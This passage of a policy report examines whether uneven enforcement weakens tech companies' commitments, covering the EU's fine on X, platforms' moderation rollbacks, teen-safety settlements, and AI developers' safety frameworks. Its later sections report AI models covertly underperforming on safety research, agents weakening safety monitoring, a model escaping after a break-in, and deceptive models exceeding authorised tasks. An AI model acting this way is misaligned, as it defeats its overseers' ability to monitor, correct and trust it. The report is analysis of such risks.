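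The US government treated the case as an attack on an American company. Before the Commission announced the fine, Vice President JD Vance accused it of punishing X for refusing to censor people, although none of the three grounds for the fine required X to take down a post. Later that month the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation from entering the United States.

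X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that this was the department's second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months. In July the department had sought to join a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine.

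Other American platforms might conclude from this that Washington would defend them too, or that only Musk gets such help. Neither conclusion would reassure a Chinese platform.

X offered to change its conduct while it fought the fine. It had 60 working days to propose changes to its checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's plan on July 15, 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). The accepted plan is some evidence of specific deterrence, though X still had to carry it out.

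Larger fines followed for two Chinese shopping platforms. Temu had to pay €200 million, and the Commission accepted its action plan in October (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). In July, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to police the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026). It is easier to prove that a toy is dangerous than that a platform has managed the risk of disinformation badly, though a cynic might add that the Commission had found targets Washington would not defend.

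On December 3, 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been seen billions of times in the EU, and that Meta had left the risk largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the preliminary finding. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The Commission opened these proceedings in April 2024, so Meta waited longer for a preliminary finding on scams than X waited for its fine. This suggests that the long interval in X's case was normal for the Commission.

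### What other platforms changed

Several of X's competitors loosened their moderation after Musk took over, but most of the changes have at least one other plausible cause.

| Date | Change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Meta says Donald Trump may return to Facebook and Instagram | His two-year suspension had run its course |
| February 2023 | Meta starts selling verification badges | A new source of revenue |
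| June 2023 | YouTube stops removing false claims of fraud in the 2020 US election | Worry about restricting political speech before the next election |
| August 2024 | Meta closes CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track popular posts | Meta had stopped admitting new users in January 2022, before Musk bought Twitter |
| December 2024 | YouTube tells moderators to leave up more rule-breaking videos that are in the public interest | Trump's election victory a month earlier |
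| January 2025 | Meta announces the end of fact-checking in the US and loosens its rules on hateful speech | Trump's return to office; complaints about biased fact-checkers |
| September 2025 | YouTube offers a way back to people it banned for misinformation about COVID-19 or elections | An investigation by Republicans in Congress |

YouTube's June 2023 decision came about a week after Twitter left the code. That is too soon for a large company to have rewritten its policy in response, so the two decisions probably had a common cause or were unrelated.

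Meta's verification badges are a better example of imitation, since Twitter had begun selling its checkmark to anyone a few months earlier. However, Meta required buyers to show government identification, so it did not copy the lack of identity checks for which the Commission later fined X.

### What they dropped from the code

In January 2025, when the code was about to become part of the DSA, the companies filed new lists of the measures they would adopt. Democracy Reporting International compared these with the 2022 lists. The organisation has signed the code and wants companies to promise more, but its count comes from the companies' own documents. The totals below count a measure once for each service that adopted it.

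| Company | Services | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | 122 (55%) |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | 42 (37%) |
| Google | YouTube, Google Search, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | 61 (28%) |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | 39 (13%) |

YouTube went from 77 measures to 58, LinkedIn from 99 to 47 and Facebook from 112 to 96. Support for fact-checkers fell most, from an average of 6.6 of the 12 measures per service in 2022 to 2.4.

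Some of the companies' reasons were better than others. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they ban such advertisements. That is reasonable, although a ban also needs enforcing. LinkedIn said that fact-checking was out of proportion to the platform's risks, but its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation as likely and critical, with a high overall risk. Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for YouTube and its search engine.

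The timing of these cuts suggests that X's departure did not set them off. The other companies stayed for another 20 months after X left, and Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* names X as the only notable absentee when they made their commitments official. They reduced those commitments just before auditors would start checking them. The size of the cuts also fits poorly with the idea that the companies were imitating X. Microsoft cut the most, although LinkedIn and Bing are not close competitors of X, and Meta cut the least, although it was about to copy X openly in the United States.

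The more likely explanation is that companies are more reluctant to make a promise once somebody can enforce it. A company that would happily sign a vague commitment to "media literacy" may hesitate when an auditor has to decide whether it has complied, and LinkedIn cited this difficulty. Companies may also have been dropping promises they had never kept. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European fact-checking network EFCSN, says that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before formally abandoning them. If so, the 31% drop across all services overstates how much their conduct changed.

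TikTok provides the clearest evidence of conditional cooperation. It agreed to keep certain fact-checking measures only if other companies with similar services did the same. X had already left, so one departure was evidently not enough to make TikTok drop the measures. Democracy Reporting International expected TikTok to follow if Meta also withdrew.

### Did X's example matter?

Meta's announcement of January 7, 2025 is the best evidence that X's approach to moderation influenced other platforms. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company would replace American fact-checkers with a system of notes written by users, similar to the one on X. Joel Kaplan, the head of global affairs, said that Meta had seen the approach work on X. When Meta began testing its version that March, it used X's published algorithm.

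But Twitter launched the system Meta copied in January 2021, before Musk owned the company. It was called Birdwatch and supplemented Twitter's other moderation. A platform can adopt such a system without lowering its standards. TikTok introduced its own version in 2025 and kept working with fact-checkers. Meta weakened its practice by dropping its fact-checkers, and Zuckerberg gave other reasons for that. He called them politically biased and described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point. When asked, Trump said Meta was "probably" responding to his past threats against Zuckerberg.

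Meta's executives also had a motive to exaggerate X's influence, since Musk was then one of Trump's closest allies and praising his product had no downside. Meta kept its fact-checkers for more than two years after Musk bought Twitter, then dropped them two months after Trump won the election.

Musk's cuts may have had more influence on staffing. In a podcast interview in June 2023, Zuckerberg said they were probably good for the industry and that other executives had wanted to make similar changes but had been shy about it. He was talking mainly about layers of management, not moderators. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, told NBC News the same month that Musk's cost-cutting had reassured him that a company like his could become a good business. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and advertising was weak, so many would have cut jobs anyway. Meta announced 11,000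 layoffs within a week of Musk's first round, too soon for Musk to have inspired them.

Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, put more weight on intimidation. In a New York Times essay in September 2023, he argued that lawsuits, congressional hearings and online attacks on individual employees were making platforms reluctant to make controversial decisions. Roth knew the work from the inside, but he was not a neutral observer, because he had been the target of such attacks, including from Musk. On his account, X's competitors were responding more to this political pressure than to X.

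Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. A competitor that depended on large advertisers therefore also had good reason to wait before following X, whatever regulators did.

Regulators could have spared a company only in Europe, because no American law required fact-checking. In the same month that Meta announced the end of fact-checking in the US, it kept nearly all its fact-checking measures in the EU's code, although it warned that it might reconsider. Meta had the same managers and the same view of X in both places, so the DSA probably explains part of the difference, though Meta may also just have been starting with the US. YouTube dropped every fact-checking measure in Europe under the same law, so the threat of enforcement was not enough to stop all of X's competitors from abandoning these measures.

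### Meta's settlement over teenagers

American states took action against Meta instead of sparing it. In August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial over claims that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, 51 attorneys general announced a settlement worth up to about $17 billion. A judge had approved it by the next day, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). Meta denied the allegations.

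Teenagers in the participating states get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which they need a parent's permission to lift. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes by default, offer an unpersonalised feed and get better at recognising users' ages. Most of the terms last ten years.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can report concerns directly to the states. In Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, notes that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Competitors will therefore see what Meta promised but not how well it complies.

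About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. Spread over ten years, that averages 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. The states receive the other $5 billion or so only if Meta's competitors accept similar restrictions and make matching payments. Meta names YouTube and TikTok as these competitors, and Bansal and Hendrix read the agreement as also covering Snap. If the competitors sign up, Meta will tighten its own limits further.

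Meta argues that a teenager shut out of one app will move to another. Its legal agreement with the states is a form of conditional cooperation in which the states are responsible for bringing in the other companies. This could reduce uneven enforcement, but it also gives the states a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to pursue particular companies, whether or not their conduct was as bad as Meta's. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, compares the arrangement to a bounty and reports finding no precedent for it.

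TikTok settled first, reaching an agreement with Alabama on September 25. Its terms resemble Meta's and in places use the same wording, including the two-hour limit and the night-time block. Keller puts the initial payment at $116.2 million, with another $183.8 million to come if enough other states settle. However, Keller finds TikTok's product commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's, and they cover only teenagers in Alabama. TikTok had already set a default 60-minute limit for minors in 2023, which they could extend themselves.

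Meta's example probably influenced the wording of TikTok's settlement with Alabama more than TikTok's decision to settle. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the trial was due to start the following Monday, and TikTok had already settled several private cases just before trial.

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, refused to join Meta's settlement and said that the platform already had safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *YouTube CEO rejects joining Meta child safety settlement* (2026). YouTube almost certainly knew it could be held liable too, since a Los Angeles jury had found earlier in the year that both it and Meta had designed their platforms to hook young users. Within three months of one of the largest settlements in the industry's history, one named competitor had made similar changes in a single state, under threat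 of its own trial, and the other had declined.

The states did not treat Meta uniformly either. Texas negotiated its own $1 billion settlement, while Florida kept litigating and said the others had settled for "peanuts".

### When platforms are the enforcers

Platforms also enforce their own rules unevenly across billions of users. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed a Facebook programme called cross-check, which gave prominent accounts an extra review before the company removed their posts. It covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020, and some were exempt from certain penalties. In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them before Facebook took them down. In an internal review that year, the company admitted, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

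Meta had a sensible reason to give some users' posts a second review before deleting them, since wrongly deleting a head of government's post does more damage than wrongly deleting a holiday photo. But the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, concluded in 2022 that the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than the human rights aims the company had claimed for it. Decisions took more than five days on average, and harmful posts could stay up in the meantime. Public agencies also have reasons to be careful with powerful firms, and can end up sparing them from enforcement in much the same way.

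Nobody has measured whether cross-check made ordinary users behave worse, and most had never heard of it before 2021. But researchers have tested how visible rules and removals affect behavior. *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes an experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13 million subscribers. A notice at the top of a randomly chosen share of 2,190 discussions set out the forum's rules. In those discussions, newcomers' compliance was more than eight percentage points higher, and about 70% more newcomers took part.

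In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments that scored just high enough for Facebook's software to delete them with comments that scored slightly too low, a method similar to Matthew Johnson's in his work on OSHA press releases. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

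When users post fewer insults after a moderator deletes one, the cause may be general deterrence, or the argument may have died down because there was no insult left to answer. A developer that skips a safety test does not provoke its competitors the way an insult provokes other users.

The notice on r/science probably worked in part by telling newcomers about rules they did not know. Frontier developers employ lawyers to read the rules and, under SB 53, write much of their content themselves. They also decide slowly, with large sums at stake, whereas a user can post an insult in seconds and lose little if a moderator removes it. A user who dislikes a moderator's decision can appeal or leave, but cannot get the US Justice Department to intervene, as X did.

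## What AI companies did with their safety commitments

AI developers were falling short of their safety promises before any enforcer could punish them. A year after the 2023 White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that compliance was patchy. OpenAI paid outsiders to report security flaws but excluded problems with its models, even though the commitment covered them. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, a danger the commitments mention. OpenAI finished its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, and a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

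Any claim that unpunished breaches later wore these practices down has to start from that low level.

### How the companies score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the newest systematic assessment of those commitments, scored companies' conduct against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft each scored at least 60%. Those five and OpenAI were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. The scores reflected only public evidence, so a company that did the work without disclosing it would lose points. The paper also found the promises so vague that it was often unclear what a company had to do, and the White House had created no way to monitor compliance.

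The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project said in a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

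*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%. The comparison was harsh because those industries have had decades to develop their standards. The evaluation also covered only what the companies had written down.

The most recent grades, from July 2026, are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators and asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies.

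| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- (none published) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- (none published) |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
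| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F (none published) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F (none published) |

Four companies' grades fell, one rose and three did not change, which is weak evidence of a decline in safety practice. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Some indicators have little to do with safety practice, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which a company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to endorse. xAI's grade fell further, but for the first time it also did not answer the institute's survey.

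The experts' comments are more worrying than the grades. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The index uses evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before the summer's break-ins, so it does not cover anything the companies did in response.

### Late reports and limited outside testing

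Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a model card or system card, with each major model. In 2025, three developers released models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

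The three lapses came within four months, so the companies may have been copying one another. But each was also hurrying to match the others' models, which would explain the lapses without any copying. No law then required these reports, so no enforcer had excused any company for a lapse.

Google had another dispute in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. It updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When Gallagher asked where they were, Google answered that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model.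 If so, the public used the model for seven days before Google published its safety report.

xAI broke a clearer rule. Its first framework, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders. The full version came six months after the Seoul deadline and barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%.

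Outside testing has held up better, at least in form. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still gave their models to government testers in the US and Britain, although no regulation required it. Hersey saw this cooperation as part of an effort to avoid strict rules. The experts for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its own safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay some of their outside testers. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its own use of a model. It said that outsiders finished their tests only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time, which is late for a model that might attack other computers from inside the company.

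### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic loosened parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy long before it gave up the central pledge. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic extended the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six in October 2024. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer had to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the dangers in question would come mainly from people tricking the model into helping them, not from stolen copies. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the release.

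On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the original had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

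The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. One measure that moved to the industry recommendations is a security standard strict enough to keep out skilled state-backed hackers. Anthropic also added obligations to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, show the most important reports to outside reviewers, and have a third party check roughly once a year that it followed its own procedures.

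*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. On that reading, the company weakened only a promise about the future. A promise that pushes a company to deny that its models are dangerous may also be worse than a softer one. But the original promise was the strictest any frontier developer had made, and other companies had noticed it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" One of the Future of Life Institute's experts thought the retreat had undermined every developer's framework.

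In its policy, Anthropic describes the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, but says this "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for its competitors to behave badly in future, and did not say that any had already gone unpunished for doing so.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Three of the leading developers have now written conditional cooperation into their frameworks.

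In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In the same update, OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). The company is rewriting the framework but was still using it in September 2026.

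Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a broader clause. It warns that some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider the protections on other companies' models. If those models are equally capable but poorly protected, the framework says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to tell anyone when this reasoning changes a decision.

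Anthropic instead lists the situations in which it will be strict. If it has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay development as long as necessary to contain the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its serious competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will match them. If some competitors are careless and close behind, it makes no firm commitment, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

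Google's clause is the clearest example of how one company's conduct can spread. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, each with a safeguard that stops criminals from using it to write malware. The first company removes its safeguard, and ten criminal gangs start using its model. If the second company removes its own, it might help only one more gang, because the other ten already have what they need. It can therefore call the added risk low and remove the safeguard. The third company can then make the same argument with more justification.

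If an enforcer then makes the first company restore its safeguard, the gangs switch to the second company's model or the third's. Each of those two can argue that restoring its own safeguard would achieve nothing while the other's is missing. The enforcer now has to act against all three companies, which it could have avoided by acting swiftly against the first.

The idea behind these clauses is sensible. A safeguard that stops nobody still annoys legitimate users, and a company that loses customers by keeping it may not make anyone safer. But each company estimates the added risk itself and gains sales if its estimate is low.

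Courts could reinforce the effect. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that judges often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. A safety practice that most developers follow can become part of the legal standard of care. If most drop it, a victim's lawyers will find it harder to argue that omitting it was negligent.

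None of the three companies is known to have relaxed a safeguard under its clause. However, they read one another's documents. A footnote in Google's framework links to Anthropic's policy updates, to the separate document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, and to OpenAI's announcement of its clause about competitors.

### Did the changes follow an unpunished breach?

| Date | What companies did | What enforcers had visibly done |
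|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about competitors | No frontier AI law in force |
| August 2025 | xAI releases a model that exceeds its own limit on lying | EU duties begin, but the Commission cannot yet enforce them |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards; Anthropic drops its pause pledge | SB 53 in force since January; no public action on the complaint against OpenAI |
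| April 2026 | Google updates its framework | Still no public action on the complaint |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework for legal compliance | Still no public action on the complaint |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some of its training | The EU gains enforcement powers; Alabama subpoenas OpenAI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI discloses six more incidents and shelves a model | California subpoenas OpenAI |
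| October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more incidents | More states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT |
| November 2026 | OpenAI reports that a model secretly did worse work on safety research | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in |

No company has publicly justified weakening a commitment by pointing to a competitor's unpunished breach. The dates don't suggest an unspoken link either. OpenAI wrote its clause eight months before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its pledge within three weeks of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, too soon for anyone to have expected California to act. A complete rewrite of a safety policy also takes longer than three weeks to prepare.

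Google's update of April 17 is a better test, because by then the complaint against OpenAI had gone about two months without a public response. Google mostly tightened its rules. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed a higher security standard and new thresholds for less severe risks, but criticised the lack of accountability to anyone outside the company.

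OpenAI's document of May 28 comes closest to imitation. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic separated its legal framework from its detailed voluntary policy, and no enforcer publicly objected. Five months later, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for California and EU law, and said that its Preparedness Framework covered practices beyond legal requirements. This may make it harder to repeat the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI can now argue that SB 53 binds it only to the newer document. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the change. Anthropic broke no rule by separating the two, so even if OpenAI copied the arrangement, that would not be contagion.

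Anthropic cited weak regulation, but it complained that no rule held every developer to the same standard, not that an enforcer had applied a rule unevenly. Uneven enforcement could later matter because Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions only when it has "strong evidence" that they can contain the risk. A public enforcer that checks every developer could supply that evidence. If the enforcer ignored an obvious breach, Anthropic would have more reason to doubt the other developers.

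### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence against a general decline. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its unreleased model Astra. "Critical" is the highest grade in its framework, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. New monitoring would use about 20% of the computing power used by the work it covered.

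Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development for safety reasons, and that its framework had committed it to do so at this threshold. OpenAI thus kept a voluntary promise when doing so was expensive and competitors were free to go on training.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept in full, since its own account lists the break-in first among the reasons for urgency. It also had a lapse to correct. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. But OpenAI announced the pause before Alabama or California had sent it a subpoena, so the subpoenas cannot have caused it.

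In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. California was already investigating the company, so fear of enforcement may have contributed to the decision. Fear of embarrassment may have contributed too, since business customers do not want software that deceives them. OpenAI also gave up little by shelving the model, because it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even so, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 if it had believed safety rules no longer mattered.

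### Disclosure after the lawsuits

OpenAI published more about its safety incidents as the year went on, the opposite of what we would expect if legal trouble makes developers secretive. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on September 16 the company described six further incidents and a new internal process for reporting them. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, Fortune reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). By then it faced Florida's lawsuit and subpoenas from Alabama and California.

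Two of OpenAI's later disclosures were especially awkward. On October 20 it described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. On November 4, in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", it reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were presented as safety research, compared with about 16% when they were presented as work on making AI more capable. The model did not reveal that it was doing worse work, and outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap themselves.

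These disclosures came before California's suit of November 16, which quotes some of OpenAI's publications against it. Any chilling effect would be strongest after that date, but less than three weeks have passed, which is too little time to detect one. Two days after the suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which includes a section on how the company discloses incidents. However, describing general policy is much less risky than disclosing a new incident.

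The rising count could also be misleading. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so OpenAI was partly working through a backlog. Subpoenas may have encouraged publication, because a company that expects investigators to find an incident has little to lose by announcing it first. The count of 19 is also far below the more than 80 in California's complaint. Even if the two counts cover different things, nobody outside the company can tell what share of its incidents OpenAI has made public.

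Anthropic is a better case for judging the effect on competitors, because California had not sued it. It had watched state investigators pursue OpenAI since the summer and knew that Bonta's office was looking at Anthropic too. On October 9 Anthropic still published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", an account of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is the opposite of what a company would do if it had learned from OpenAI's experience to monitor and publish less.

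Anthropic may have had other motives. New York's reporting duty begins in January 2027, so developers had reason to get used to reporting, and openness suits Anthropic's image as the careful developer.

### Competition, politics and better information

Competition explains the weakened pledges better than uneven enforcement does. Anthropic's executives said so openly, and Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulators' involvement. The timing supports this explanation, even though companies have an interest in presenting commercial decisions as necessary. Competition was intense throughout the period in which the pledges weakened, and for most of that period there was hardly any enforcement.

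Government policy pushed in the same direction. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. The recommendation came a month after Anthropic's retreat, so it cannot have caused it, but it gave developers no reason to expect that federal rules would soon bind their competitors.

Some changes reflected better knowledge. Anthropic found that assessing its models every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, before any model could hack into well-defended systems unaided, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A framework that never changed would be useless by now, but a change deserves more suspicion when it exempts a model the company is about to release, as xAI's exception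 for coding models did.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press, in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026), also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

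The companies had already weakened their pledges when the suit was filed, so it cannot explain those changes. It also did not immediately stop the defendants from speaking publicly. They signed the White House pledge less than two weeks later, and in October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still called for "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures, to control the pace of development.

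An antitrust claim could do more harm if it survives in court. Antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to hold back a product much more harshly than one company's decision to do so alone. A promise to be careful as long as everyone else is careful falls between the two, and a plaintiff could call it an invitation to collude. Company lawyers might then prefer a clause like Google's, which allows a developer to relax when others do, over one like Anthropic's, which commits it to match their restraint. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption for AI safety work but wanted regulators to publish guidance, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026).

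## How an enforcer with few staff can make its threats believed

If AI developers believe that a breach will bring a lawsuit, most will comply and the enforcer will rarely have to sue. But if one breaks the rule anyway, the enforcer may be better off not suing. Suppose a developer has skipped a required safety test, and a suit would cost the attorney general's office $5 million in staff time and bring in a $1 million penalty. The suit cannot undo the breach and might fail, and dropping it would save the office at least $4 million. Other developers can work this out in advance. If they expect the office to back down, the threat of a suit gives them no reason to run the test.

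Economists call a policy *time inconsistent* when it is the best one to announce beforehand but no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and people would stay away if they were sure it would never pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, building dams and levees is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build, unless a law forbids it.

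Kydland and Prescott also pointed out that a new administration changes expectations before its officials have done anything. The crypto exchange Kraken acted on such a change in expectations when it resumed staking in the US ten days after the SEC's chairman left.

### A reputation for acting

An enforcer might sue at a loss to deter other firms. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this reasoning can fail. In his puzzle, a chain store faces one would-be competitor after another, each in a different town. A price war against the first would cost the store money but might scare off the rest. In the last town, there is nobody left to scare, so the store gives in. The second-to-last competitor knows the store will give in there regardless, so fighting in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights.

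Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. Even a store that hates fighting then has a reason to fight early on, because giving in once would reveal its weakness to everybody. In their example, competitors start out only 10% confident that the store enjoys fighting, and each would enter if it thought a fight less than 50% likely. All but the last three competitors stay out, however long the series.

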